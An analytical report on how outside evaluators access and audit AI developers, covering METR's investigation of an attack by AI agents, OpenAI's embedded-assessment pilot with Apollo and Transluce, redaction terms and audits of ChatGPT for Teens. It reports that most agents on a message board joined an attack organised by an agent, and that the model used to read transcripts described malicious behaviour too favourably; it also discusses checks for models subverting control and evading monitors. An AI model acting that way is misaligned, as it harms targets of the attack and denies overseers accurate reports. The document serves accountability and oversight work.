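The original plan was two days on site. For the first two visits, the team had about 285 transcripts that OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of a break-in. A sample chosen that way can help reconstruct an attack but cannot show how many agents stayed out of it. After the team pointed out gaps in its drafts, OpenAI invited it back and supplied 1,196 transcripts, this time from a simple search for agents that had used the message board. The team could then estimate that over 90% of the 533 agents already active on the board had quickly joined in.

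The extra visits also corrected a basic misunderstanding. The team had thought that "PHASEONE", which kept appearing in the messages, was a stage in one of the agents' projects. On the third visit, it learned that PHASEONE was an agent that had organised much of the work. If OpenAI had kept to the original two days, the published account would probably have left out one of the main organisers.

Six days was too little time to read the transcripts, which often ran to millions of tokens each. The team had GPT-5.6 Sol do most of the reading, although agents running on the same model had taken part in the attack. OpenAI raised the team's rate limit tenfold to help. The model produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, but it made errors that took the team some time to catch and sometimes described malicious behaviour too favourably. METR writes that it could not be sure of detecting a deliberate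 lie. More time would have allowed more checking by hand, though METR thinks an investigation this large would not have been feasible in the time it had without AI.

OpenAI deserves credit for the second and third visits, which it could have refused. In a footnote, METR gives valuable first-hand evidence of the pressure that this dependence on a company's cooperation creates. It explains that its work relies on good relationships with companies, and that the investigators knew a report might discourage developers from calling in outsiders after future incidents. These considerations affected judgement calls in drafting, editing and redaction, although METR stands by its substantive conclusions.

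A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* blamed OpenAI for its "extremely restrictive terms". The commenter wanted investigators to have the kind of access that the National Transportation Safety Board has when it investigates an air crash in the United States, by law if necessary. The comparison is fair on independence, but crash investigators follow procedures agreed over decades, while METR and OpenAI were working out theirs within weeks of the attack.

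### What "employee-like" might mean

In September 2026 the heads of several AI companies called for outside evaluators to work inside their companies. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter links to statements by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Elon Musk. Anthropic promised employee-level access, and Altman then promised the same for OpenAI, according to *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026). Altman pledged "employee-like access" on 12 September, according to EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026).

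Promising an evaluator the same access as an employee is imprecise, because employees have different levels of access. The head of a training team can open training records that a salesperson cannot. Large companies also restrict what their own researchers can see. A developer could give an evaluator a badge, a laptop and a junior engineer's permissions, and reasonably claim to have kept the promise.

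The signatories of the letter tried to close this gap six days later. They set five conditions, covering independence, multiple evaluators, openness, retaliation and access. The fifth is access equal to that of "highly privileged employees". They say evaluators should have the same relevant systems, data, tools and physical spaces as the senior staff who carry out similar risk assessments, and be able to talk to staff candidly and one-on-one. They accept exceptions for data that belongs to customers and other third parties.

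They also limit the access to what each evaluation requires. This is sensible, since someone checking a model for deception doesn't need payroll records. But even the strongest version of the promise then depends on how the parties define the evaluation. If a developer can define it as a study of one dataset, it can meet the condition by giving the evaluator the same access to that dataset as a senior employee has.

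Some earlier arrangements were broader in some respects. Under terms OpenAI published in November 2025, outside testers by default received models intended for the public or for use in products, with deeper access where the company judged it necessary. They used their own methods to investigate the open-ended question of what a model could do. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, several developers gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chain of thought, and shared unpublished information about how they used and monitored AI. METR assessed each company as a whole and designed the exercise to be repeated regularly, whether or not a new product was due. This prevents a developer from leaving a risky system out of scope simply because it does not plan to sell it.

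### The pilot at OpenAI

On 22 September, OpenAI published its own account of what outside assessors should examine. Constantin reports that the company wanted them to review its safety cases, which are structured arguments that it is managing an activity's risks adequately. The reviews would cover training, testing, internal use and public release. Assessors would ask whether the training rewarded deception and whether staff had followed the conditions in the safety case. OpenAI also wanted them to challenge its assumptions and look for risks it had missed.

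OpenAI then published *Our first phase of embedded assessments* on 16 November. It had signed up Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire for the pilot, which it presented as fulfilling its commitments under the White House Accord. According to Mowshowitz, the announcement did not mention Altman's pledge. OpenAI offered the four organisations "some of the same internal resources our researchers use", depending on what each evaluation needed.

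The four organisations have different jobs. Apollo Research is sending six people for four months to find out whether models try to subvert the company's control over them. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review, starting in early December, of how well the company's own tests detect problems such as deception and manipulation.

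Goodfire studies the internal workings of models, and its findings are mainly for OpenAI's researchers to use in improving safety. Mowshowitz thinks this looks a lot like contract work. It may be very useful, but it is closer to research access, and OpenAI should not count it as a check on itself just because it belongs to the same programme.

The table compares OpenAI's September promises with what evaluators had asked for and what the pilot offers.

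| Term | Promised in September | Evaluators' requests | Agreed in November |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Level of access | "Employee-like" | The access of senior employees who do similar risk assessments | Some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use |
| Systems and stages | Training, testing, internal use and public release | Apollo: training, testing and internal use, plus a check on whether subversive reasoning would be detectable | METR: one training run. Transluce: a handful of models and selected tests. Apollo: selected models, checkpoints and records, now in dispute |
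| Questions | Assessors challenge OpenAI's assumptions and look for risks it missed | Freedom to choose any reasonable method without retaliation | METR: its own priorities within the run. Apollo: four claims. Transluce: the quality of OpenAI's tests |
| Timing | Scrutiny earlier in development | Apollo: persistent access | Apollo: four months. Transluce: six weeks |

In the summer, METR had seven fixed questions about an incident. In the pilot, it is limited to the records of a single training run, but it can decide what to look for and change its mind as it goes. It can sample the relevant checkpoints, the model's attempts at tasks, and the company's own records of suspected misbehaviour. This is much better for finding problems that nobody anticipated, though a clean result would apply only to that run.

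Transluce writes that its level of access is "not comparable to 'employee-level' or 'employee-like' access". Its chief executive, Jacob Steinhardt, had signed the open letter in a personal capacity two months earlier. Transluce calls the pilot a first step and plans a fuller assessment with broader access in early 2027. Starting small is a reasonable way to build trust and sort out practical problems, but it also gives OpenAI credit for hosting evaluators before they have the access that was meant to make their work credible.

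### People, messages and appeals

OpenAI has to approve each member of Transluce's staff who joins the pilot. It can screen them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest, which are legitimate concerns for people who will work with unreleased models. But it could use the same power to turn away the person most likely to find a problem. The report would then contain less on that person's specialty, and readers would have no reason to suspect the cause. Evaluators can guard against this by publishing how many of their proposed staff the developer refused, and on which permitted grounds.

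Interviews with employees are the quickest way to find out which records matter. The letter's signatories want these interviews to be candid and one-on-one, because an engineer sitting next to a manager is likely to give the official version. OpenAI's pilot includes discussions with researchers and engineers, but Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. When evaluators cannot interview freely, their reports tend to describe the company's written procedures, with little about how people follow them in practice.

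Internal messages show what people thought before they knew an evaluator would ask. If a monitoring system failed in March, messages from that month could show whether anyone noticed and what they decided to do. OpenAI's announcement lists checkpoints, source code, data, monitoring systems and technical documents among the resources available to assessors, but not staff emails or chats. Apollo's first stage includes records of changes OpenAI made to its training, which should reveal some of the same decisions. Without messages, an evaluator can often establish that something went wrong but not who knew about it, so the report will usually describe a failure without assigning responsibility.

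Evaluators also need a way to request more access after they start. Transluce can make such requests, and OpenAI decides whether to grant them. If Transluce disagrees with a decision, it can appeal first to its contact at the company, then to executives and to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, or it can raise concerns with the committee directly. The committee is independent of OpenAI's managers but is still part of OpenAI's own governance. Appeals also need to be quick, because a two-week appeal would use up a third of Transluce's pilot, and a developer could effectively refuse a request by answering slowly.

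Transluce will report publicly what it requested, what OpenAI approved or declined, and how those decisions affected its conclusions. This is probably the pilot's most useful term for outsiders, because it lets them take refusals into account when they judge the conclusions. A good agreement would also set a deadline for each request, by which the company must provide either the material or a written reason that the evaluator can publish.

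### "One part of one model's training"

The arrangement with Apollo was in dispute within three weeks. Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI was limiting the whole assessment to "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo". He added that OpenAI was disappointed that Apollo had tried to sway its decisions before the talks had finished. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) quotes both statements.

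The two accounts may be closer than they sound. Chen objected to Meinke's description, but he did not state that Apollo would get more than one part of one model's training at first, and his word "initial" suggests that more could follow. In its announcement, OpenAI had promised "selected public and unreleased models and training checkpoints" for the first of two stages, along with monitoring systems and the behaviour they had flagged. The plural "models" is hard to reconcile with Meinke's account of the scope, but the announcement did not specify how many models Apollo would see or who would select them.

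EconoTimes reports that Apollo had already said, before this dispute, that the pilot did not meet its standards for a credible embedded evaluation. Researchers at Nightingale, a nonprofit AI safety group, wrote in a memo that the access was less than OpenAI had announced and "is insufficient to assess the claims scoped for Apollo's assessment".

Nightingale's second point does not depend on who is right about the original promise. Apollo wants to check four claims that it regards as necessary for continuing to develop frontier AI safely. Records from one part of one model's training could show whether that part rewarded subversion, but not whether the rest of the training did, or whether models had attempted subversion while OpenAI's staff were using them. Apollo might also be unable to test the model or the monitoring around it, depending on what the agreed part includes.

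Finding no problem is weaker evidence when an evaluation covers less of a model's training. Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 20% chance that exactly one of five parts of the training rewarded subversion, and that each part is equally likely to be the one. An evaluator who examines the right part notices the problem 90% of the time and never raises a false alarm. If the evaluator examines all five parts and finds nothing, the chance that a problem exists falls from 20% to about 2%. If the evaluator examines only one part, it falls to 17%, assuming that part was picked at random. If the developer picked a part it already knew to be clean, readers would learn nothing from the result.

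As of 5 December, Apollo and OpenAI were still negotiating, so Apollo may yet get what it needs. Faisal points out that the outcome matters beyond the pilot, because OpenAI has cited outside assessors as a reason not to rely on government-led oversight. The dispute might not have arisen if the agreement had listed the models, stages of training and types of record, with dates for each. If security prevents the developer from listing them in advance, the evaluator could choose from a complete inventory on site.

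Apollo's public complaint was a form of appeal, and probably the strongest one available. OpenAI's objection to it is understandable, since it is hard to negotiate when the other side is posting about the negotiations. But the complaint let outsiders learn about the disagreement in December, while there was still time to fix it, rather than months later from the limitations section of a report. If an agreement had barred Apollo from discussing its terms, outsiders would not have learned about the disagreement that early.

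### What Anthropic let METR find

Evaluators who cooperate with a company can get results that no outsider could get alone, including some the company would probably rather not see published. In October 2026, for example, METR published *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems*, an unflattering review that it had carried out with OpenAI's consent. METR's work at Anthropic shows more clearly what time and access can add.

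From 12 August to 29 October, the equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic to find out how much AI was speeding up the company's research. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal test scores, staff numbers, the computing power used for training, and data on how employees used AI, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). METR took no payment, but Anthropic let it use its models for free for the work.

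METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November, concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, at least on tasks with clear specifications. The main evidence was an index that combines scores on many tests. Since October 2025, the index had grown 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8).

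Other ways of analysing the same data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure fell to 1.4, perhaps because the index had underrated Anthropic's earlier models, or because the company tunes its models less closely to benchmarks than its competitors do. METR would not be surprised if the true figure were nearer 1.3 or 3.

METR also guessed that AI accounted for about 80% of the current acceleration. This question most needed inside access, because an outsider can plot the scores of released models and see the line get steeper, but can't tell from that whether the cause is AI, more staff or more computing power. With Anthropic's internal data, METR could compare these explanations. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that METR was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain the change. The 80%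 figure is much less certain, and METR thinks other factors probably mattered more in late 2025.

Some of this precision disappeared as the news spread. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems "around twice as quickly as it was a year ago", without the restriction to well-specified tasks in its summary. METR's evidence is weaker for messier work, which has no clear right answer to score.

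The most awkward finding for Anthropic came from comparing the public and private versions of its August risk report. In the public version, the company reported that AI was speeding up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes how the private version, which Anthropic shared with METR, put the central estimate just below two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely too high than too low, but added that the factor could plausibly exceed two overall. METR calculated an acceleration of 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

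Anthropic's public statement was true, since 1.97 is less than 2, but it left readers with a more comfortable impression than the private figures justified. Only someone with both versions could have pointed that out. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed with the company that the catastrophic risk from the models it had on 15 July was low. METR also thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold.

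METR still had less freedom than an employee. Lorica points out that its access to internal systems and unreleased models was restricted, and before publication Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. But eleven weeks gave METR time to ask further questions, and the interviews and private documents let it test the company's account against its own data. METR's team at OpenAI in the summer also depended on the company's cooperation, but it had less than a tenth of the time and a much narrower set of questions.

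## Who decides what is published

When METR assessed how fast Anthropic was improving its models, it could publish its main conclusions but not most of its best evidence. Their agreement let Anthropic remove any non-public information from the report, but let METR disclose that the company had done so. Without the right to disclose this, METR would have had to publish the report with unexplained gaps.

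### The controls a developer can hold

The mildest form of control is letting the developer read the report before it is published. The developer can then point out mistakes, but it can also lobby for gentler wording. After OpenAI commented on the August report about the Hugging Face attack, the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone, according to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026). Some of those changes may have been improvements. But softened wording is invisible to readers in a way that redactions are not, so they depend on the evaluator to mention such changes, as METR did. Publishing the developer's comments alongside the report would let readers judge the changes for themselves.

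A redaction right also lets the developer remove material, and the wording determines how much. A right to redact "any non-public information" covers nearly everything an embedded evaluator learns, since evaluators go inside a company to see what is not public. A right to approve the report is stronger still, because the developer can hold up the whole text, including conclusions that contain no secrets.

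Secrecy agreements can stop evaluators from discussing what they saw, whether in talks, interviews or later research, sometimes long after the project ends. They can also cover the terms of the evaluation, which prevents readers from finding out what other controls the developer had. The AI Evaluator Forum's open letter asks companies to limit the scope of these agreements and let evaluators describe their access and the broader terms of their work.

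A developer can also put a whole subject off limits, such as its unreleased models. Or it can require attestation, a formal confirmation by the company, before an evaluator publishes anything learned from the company's staff. The terms of OpenAI's pilot include both controls.

### What Apollo and Transluce agreed to

Apollo Research and Transluce each described their publication terms in November 2026. The table takes Apollo's terms from Mowshowitz's quotation of them and Transluce's from its own announcement.

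| Term | Apollo | Transluce |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publications | Two reports: one on training incentives, the other on tests, internal use and whether subversion would be detectable | One report on the quality of OpenAI's alignment tests |
| What OpenAI may ask to remove | Confidential information, including evidence behind conclusions, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
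| Internal-only models | No ban mentioned | No published results |
| Conversations with staff | Publishable only if OpenAI attests to the information or Apollo can establish it independently | No attestation rule mentioned |
| What the evaluator may say about the limits | How redactions affect its conclusions and readers' ability to assess them; any refusal to attest; questions it could not assess | Whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions; which requests for access OpenAI declined |
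| Who gets the unredacted version | No recipient mentioned | The Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

Apollo's rule about unfavourable findings is probably the most valuable line in either set of terms, but it will be hard to enforce. A damaging finding usually contains some confidential information, and OpenAI can object to that information instead of the finding. For example, if Apollo discovered that a training task rewarded a model for hiding its reasoning, OpenAI could properly ask Apollo to leave out the task's design, and Apollo could still report that such a task existed. A request to leave out the task's existence would be much harder to justify under the rule.

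Transluce mentions no equivalent rule, although it keeps editorial control of its report and will document its working conditions using the AEF-1 standard. Both organisations describe OpenAI as *requesting* redactions, which leaves it unclear who makes the final decision. Transluce can appeal against a redaction, but only through the same internal process as for refused access.

The ban on reporting about internal-only models could keep more information from readers than the redactions do. Transluce will have access to at least one such model but will publish only about models that OpenAI has released. Under such a ban, METR could have published very little about the Hugging Face attack, because most of the agents ran on an unreleased model.

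A developer may reasonably fear that results on an unreleased model will reveal to competitors what it is about to launch. That reason ends at launch, so a better clause would lift the ban then. The clause would also need a fixed end date for models the company never releases, because otherwise the results could stay secret indefinitely.

### Attestation

Attestation can serve a sound purpose. An engineer may misremember, guess, or describe a system that changed last month, and a report that repeats the mistake would be unfair to the company. Once a company has formally confirmed a statement, it is also responsible for it if it turns out to be false.

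Employees are most useful to an evaluator when they contradict the official account, but that is also when the company is least likely to confirm what they say. For example, an engineer might tell Apollo that a monitoring system was off for two weeks in March. If Apollo can find the gap in the system's logs, it can publish the finding without OpenAI's confirmation. If the logs are outside the scope of the assessment, Apollo has only the engineer's word and needs the attestation to publish it. A narrow scope therefore makes the attestation rule more restrictive.

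If OpenAI declines to attest, Apollo can say so and explain how the refusal limits its conclusions. This disclosure offers real protection, but it may expose the source. If only three people knew about the gap in March, reporting that OpenAI refused to confirm it would narrow the search for the source to those three. Apollo might have to word the disclosure so vaguely that readers learn little from it.

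### What a notice of withholding is worth

The right to tell readers that a developer withheld something, and how this limits the conclusions, is a kind of meta-transparency. It changes what readers can infer from a report that contains no bad news, even though the withheld evidence is still missing. An example with invented numbers shows how large this change is.

Suppose that 300 of 1,000 models have a serious flaw. An evaluator who detects 80% of these flaws and never raises a false alarm will find the flaw in 240 models and miss it in 60.

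If the evaluator publishes every finding, 760 reports contain no bad news, 700 of them on sound models and 60 on flawed ones. A reader of one of these reports can therefore lower the estimated chance that the model has a serious flaw from 30% to 60/760, or about 8%.

Now suppose that only 40% of the damaging findings are published. Readers see 96 damaging reports instead of 240, and the other 144 flawed models get reports that look clean. Of the 904 reports that look clean, 60 + 144 = 204 concern flawed models. The chance of a flaw after a clean report is therefore 204/904, or about 23%, even though the evaluator did the same work.

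Finally, suppose the evaluator attaches a notice whenever the developer withholds something. Developers withhold harmless secrets as well as damaging findings, so not every notice means the model is flawed. If they withhold harmless secrets in 20% of the 760 cases in which the evaluator found nothing, that adds 152 notices, 12 on models whose flaw the evaluator missed and 140 on sound models.

| What readers see | Flawed models | Sound models | Chance of a serious flaw |
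| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A published flaw | 96 | 0 | 100% |
| No bad news, but a notice of withholding | 144 + 12 = 156 | 140 | 156/296, about 53% |
| No bad news and no notice | 60 − 12 = 48 | 560 | 48/608, about 8% |

A clean report without a notice is again as reassuring as it was when the evaluator published everything, while a notice is a serious warning. Developers also gain less from secrecy, because hiding a flaw now leaves readers' suspicion at 53% instead of 23%. A developer with nothing to hide has a reason to redact less, because even a harmless cut raises suspicion from 8% to 53%.

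The result depends heavily on how often developers remove harmless material. If they did so in every report, all 904 reports without bad news would carry a notice, and a notice would indicate a 23% chance of bad news. A developer can therefore make notices nearly uninformative by redacting routinely. To prevent this, the evaluator needs the right to say whether the missing material affected its conclusions, and ideally whether it made them better or worse for the developer. Developers will probably resist letting evaluators say which, since that comes close to publishing the finding.

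### Notices in practice

METR already discloses redactions in its reports, though in different ways. In its report on risks at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in early 2026, METR stated that, apart from the cuts it marked, none of the four companies had removed anything important to METR's conclusions. In its review of Anthropic's August risk report, METR describes every redaction that was important to its conclusions.

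The November assessment of how fast Anthropic was improving its models shows the limits of the method. METR included a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss, but it found some cuts hard to describe clearly without revealing what it had agreed to leave out. Much of the missing evidence had several plausible interpretations, and researchers at both METR and Anthropic were very uncertain about it. Other experts might have interpreted it differently, but they will not see it. Brinsa complained that the public "got the verdict without the evidence", which fairly describes most of the report.

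An evaluator can also review what a developer redacts from its own publications. Anthropic published its report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 with redactions but gave METR the full text. In a March review, METR (2026) assessed the redactions against four criteria, including their scope. It also tried to mark each place where its conclusions relied on evidence that the public could not see. A developer that redacts too much then risks criticism from an evaluator that has read the full text.

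Under Transluce's agreement, the complete findings go to OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee. If Transluce finds a problem in an internal-only model, the committee can question the company's managers about it even though the public hears nothing. The AI Evaluator Forum similarly asks for "prompt and unfiltered communication" with company boards and other oversight bodies.

This protects the public only if the committee uses what it learns. Transluce's announcement doesn't mention any duty on the committee to respond to the findings or report on them publicly. The committee could easily help outsiders by stating whether the published version gives a fair picture of the full one. This would reveal no secrets, and the members would risk embarrassment if their statement later proved wrong.

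### The dispute over publication rights

The companies' public promises had suggested fewer restrictions. In September 2026, Amodei said that evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control", and OpenAI promised "editorial independence" days later. But on 13 October, Reuters cited two people familiar with the talks who said that both companies had sought significant control over publication. *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026) adds that both still wanted strict control on 5 October. By 8 October, according to one of the sources, Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have moved on.

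Anthropic told Reuters that this account did not fit all of its work. It said evaluators it has worked with before choose their own methods and findings and decide what to publish. It said it reserves the right to approve reports by new firms because they are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied wanting to approve whole reports. It said it usually removes secret details and that evaluators can say when it has made large cuts.

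Anthropic's right to sign off reports is hard to reconcile with Amodei's promise. New evaluators probably make more mistakes, but the company could correct these by commenting on a draft, without a power to refuse publication. Stan does not name the firms, though the exception might well cover Accenture, which had not evaluated Anthropic's models in this way before. Even established evaluators face limits on what they can publish, as the cuts to METR's November report show.

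Stan and Radar Digital give conflicting accounts of one piece of Reuters' evidence. Stan reports that, under a contract Reuters saw, companies let evaluators publish confidential details without consent. Radar Digital reports that certain contracts forbid this. Radar Digital's account fits better with the redaction rights that METR, Apollo and Transluce have described.

The talks also covered ways to stop evaluators from carrying secrets to rivals. One proposal would have company employees observe embedded teams, and another would bar evaluators from working at two companies at once. An observer might deter theft, but would also discourage engineers from saying anything awkward. The second proposal would do less harm if it applied to individuals instead of whole organisations, because few organisations can do this work and readers benefit when one of them can compare several developers.

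### The dismissals at OpenAI

Evaluators also depend on what employees feel free to tell them. On 1 October, Sinkewicz (2026) relayed a Wall Street Journal report that three OpenAI safety researchers had allegedly shared confidential information with an outside AI safety organisation (*OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers accused of sharing confidential company information*). OpenAI said the three had violated its protocols (CBS News, *OpenAI parts ways with 3 researchers it says mishandled sensitive information*, 2026).

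The three researchers, Tomek Korbak, Jasmine Wang and Mikita Balesni, gave their side in a letter to OpenAI's safety oversight groups. ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026) reports that Korbak was told he was fired for the way he had communicated with METR, which OpenAI had brought in to investigate the Hugging Face attack. Korbak replied that talking to METR was his job and said he had received no further details. According to the letter, Balesni was working across companies on OpenAI's commitments to keep AI possible to monitor, and had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it. Balesni believes OpenAI fired all three for putting safety ahead of its near-term corporate interests.

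OpenAI disputed this on 9 October. It called the matter a "breach of trust" and said an investigation had found violations of clear policies on sensitive information. It said the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" but did not specify what the three had done.

Without that detail, outsiders cannot tell who is right. An employee whose job includes talking to an evaluator can still disclose too much, and a company can use a vague confidentiality rule against an employee it finds troublesome. Only Korbak's account names METR, so it is also unclear whether all three cases involved it.

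The dismissals may make evaluators' work harder, whoever is right. An engineer who has watched three colleagues lose their jobs will probably say less to the next evaluator, and the researchers wrote that they feared this kind of effect. A developer can limit the damage by writing down what employees may tell evaluators and promising not to punish anyone who stays within those rules. Apollo's attestation rule might even help, because OpenAI has less reason to police what employees tell evaluators if Apollo cannot publish an employee's statement without confirmation or independent evidence.

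### When redaction is justified

A responsible evaluator would leave some things out even with complete freedom to publish. A working jailbreak, or a precise description of what a monitoring system misses, helps attackers until the developer fixes the problem. Protecting privacy and trade secrets is one reason to vet evaluators, and it can also justify cuts to their reports.

Anthropic argues that it cannot publish all its safety information because some would help malicious actors and some, such as information about training and computing power, is commercially sensitive. Instead, it gives evaluators deep access and has them share evidence and reasoned conclusions. This arrangement makes sense because a developer would show evaluators much less if it expected everything to be published. But it works only if enough of the evidence is published for readers to check the reasoning.

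Trade secrets cause the most difficulty because evaluators often need them as evidence. A person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that what companies regard as crucial intellectual property can overlap with what an evaluator needs to judge a model's risk. For example, to explain why a company is improving its models faster, METR needs figures that a rival would also want. Anthropic described its cuts to the November assessment as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a commercial reason, but people who think AI is advancing too fast would also consider it a safety reason. Outsiders cannot tell which motive decided a particular cut.

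The AI Evaluator Forum's letter avoids the question of motive by limiting what redaction may protect. It accepts only a "time-limited redaction process" for critical interests in intellectual property, customers' sensitive information, individual privacy, security and public safety, which leaves out embarrassment. The word "critical" should also exclude minor secrets, but someone has to decide which secrets are minor. An outside arbiter with permission to see the material would judge this better than either side.

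The time limit in the letter applies to the review process, so a company could not block a report by never finishing its review. Read literally, the letter would still allow the cuts to be permanent. An agreement can prevent this by setting how long each cut lasts, depending on its purpose. The evaluator could publish a jailbreak once an outsider had confirmed the fix, and training details after perhaps two years, when they would be less useful to competitors. A customer's private conversation should stay private for good. The evaluator should also be free to publish if the developer requests no cuts within a set period, such as ten working days.

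## Auditing a model without the developer's permission

An auditor who works without the developer's permission doesn't have to negotiate a contract or submit drafts for redaction. The developer can't choose the auditor, narrow the questions or set an end date for the audit. But the auditor sees only what the company shows its customers or what someone else is willing to share. Some methods also carry legal risk, because companies' terms of service often forbid them.

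### How outsiders gather evidence

The most common method is to ask a public product many questions and record the answers. An auditor can type the questions into an ordinary account or send them automatically through the developer's programming interface (API). The Center for Countering Digital Hate (CCDH), a campaign group, sent prompts about mental health, eating disorders and substance abuse to ChatGPT's API. CCDH judged 638 of the 1,200 responses (53%) harmful, according to CommBox's *Fake friend*.

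CCDH sent each prompt several times. Repetition shows how much the answers vary, but 20 answers to one prompt contain less information than single answers to 20 different prompts. If an auditor sends 60 prompts 20 times each, and answers to the same prompt have a correlation of 0.5, the 1,200 responses are equivalent to 1,200 / (1 + 19 × 0.5), or about 114, independent responses. The margin of error on a 53% result then grows from about 3 percentage points to about 9.

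Auditors on a small budget can also use the answers they have so far to help choose their next queries. *Audit Me If You Can* (2026) describes a method for fairness audits based on this approach, called active learning. In two case studies, the method needed substantially fewer queries than three simpler sampling methods.

A test persona is an account that an auditor sets up to look like a particular kind of user, such as a 13-year-old boy. Personas can show whether a product treats children differently from adults, which anonymous queries can't. Companies also use them to test each other's products. *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026) summarizes a WIRED investigation, which found that hundreds of contractors on a Meta project had posed as teenagers to test ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI. A rival has the money and motive to find faults, but its tests don't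 hold anyone to account unless someone publishes the results.

Software can play the personas when an auditor needs more conversations than people could type. Transluce simulated over 50,000 multi-turn conversations for a study published in August 2026. Axios' *Study* (2026) reports that leading models had become far less likely to encourage suicide explicitly or reinforce delusions, but that most would still help with a task such as a farewell note when the user's distress should have been apparent.

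Invented conversations may not resemble real ones. Some auditors therefore ask users to donate their data, as the news organisation The Markup did when it investigated discriminatory advertising on Facebook. Chatbot users could also donate their chat histories. However, volunteers are rarely typical, and people with embarrassing conversations are probably less willing to share them.

Documents can reveal information that querying a model would not. Journalists and campaigners use public records requests to obtain contracts and correspondence from government bodies, but these requests generally don't cover a private developer's own files, which sometimes leak. Reuters' report on the negotiations over evaluators' publication rights, for example, drew on a contract its reporters had seen. A reporter has to authenticate a leaked document, find out what came before and after it, and avoid publishing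 details that identify the source.

Auditors can even use documents that companies publish themselves. The Star's *Most AI chatbots have murky safety provisions, researchers find* (2026) reports that researchers reviewed 30 widely used AI bots and found published third-party testing data for only seven and details of known security incidents for only five. Such a review can establish what a company has disclosed, but missing test results could mean either that nobody ran a test or that nobody published the results.

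### One audit from claim to publication

Common Sense Media, an American group that advises families about digital media, published an audit of ChatGPT for Teens on 7 October 2026. OpenAI had announced the product on 18 August, promising stronger protections, including alerts to parents when a child might be in serious danger. The promise of alerts is a good claim to audit because auditors can check whether an alert arrives. They would have had to invent their own standard to test a vaguer claim, such as that the product is suitable for teenagers.

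In *ChatGPT's new teen mode isn't safe. We tested it with 4,000 prompts* (Fowler, 2026), testers posed as 13-year-olds on new accounts linked to a parent's account. They talked about harming themselves for 15 minutes, then 30, then an hour on different accounts, and no alert came. Other testers used accounts registered to adults to see whether ChatGPT would detect that the user was a child. They sent about 1,000 prompts over a week, mentioning middle-school homework and eventually stating that they were 13, but ChatGPT never switched them to the teen version.

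According to Common Sense Media's *How we conduct AI risk assessments*, the prompts are meant to resemble what young people really ask. They include exchanges of several turns, since a test of single questions might have made the product look safer than it is. In earlier work on mental health, Common Sense Media (2025) found that chatbots often gave appropriate answers in brief exchanges, but their safeguards weakened in longer conversations.

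Common Sense Media's *ChatGPT for Teens* reports a first round of testing from 13 July to 17 August, before the launch, and a second starting on 25 August. The auditors could therefore rerun many of the same tests, which gave them an unusually good control for changes in the product. In the second round, ChatGPT more often encouraged teenagers to talk to a trusted adult. But on prompts that clinical reviewers thought warranted a crisis resource, the share of responses naming a hotline fell from 33% to 23%, and referrals to a specific medical or mental health professional fell from 68% to 58%.

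Whether a ten-point fall is more than chance depends on how many prompts the reviewers flagged. If the responses are independent, a fall from 33% to 23% would be within ordinary chance variation with 100 responses in each period, but not with 400. Even a reliable difference wouldn't show that the new teen features caused the decline, since OpenAI could have changed the underlying model around the same time.

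OpenAI disputed the results. ABC News' *Some guardrails on ChatGPT for Teens don't work as promised* (2026) quotes the company as saying that most of the testing "may have begun and concluded before activation of parental controls was complete". Fowler responds that OpenAI disclosed only after the tests that activation could take several hours, and that alerts still failed to arrive well after those hours had passed.

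The auditors did receive four alerts, all on accounts with weeks of sensitive conversations. That pattern fits the auditors' view that the system misses a first disclosure, but it also fits OpenAI's explanation, because those accounts had been active long enough for the controls to start working. The failures after the activation period are evidence against OpenAI's explanation. A cleaner test would be to link new accounts and leave them idle for two days before starting the conversations. The auditors could also publish when they linked each account and sent each message.

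If OpenAI had mentioned the delay before publication, the auditors could have repeated the disputed tests. This is a practical reason to give developers a right of reply. Before publishing, an auditor can send the developer the findings, a summary of the method and a deadline, without sharing every prompt and letting the company patch the model's responses to them.

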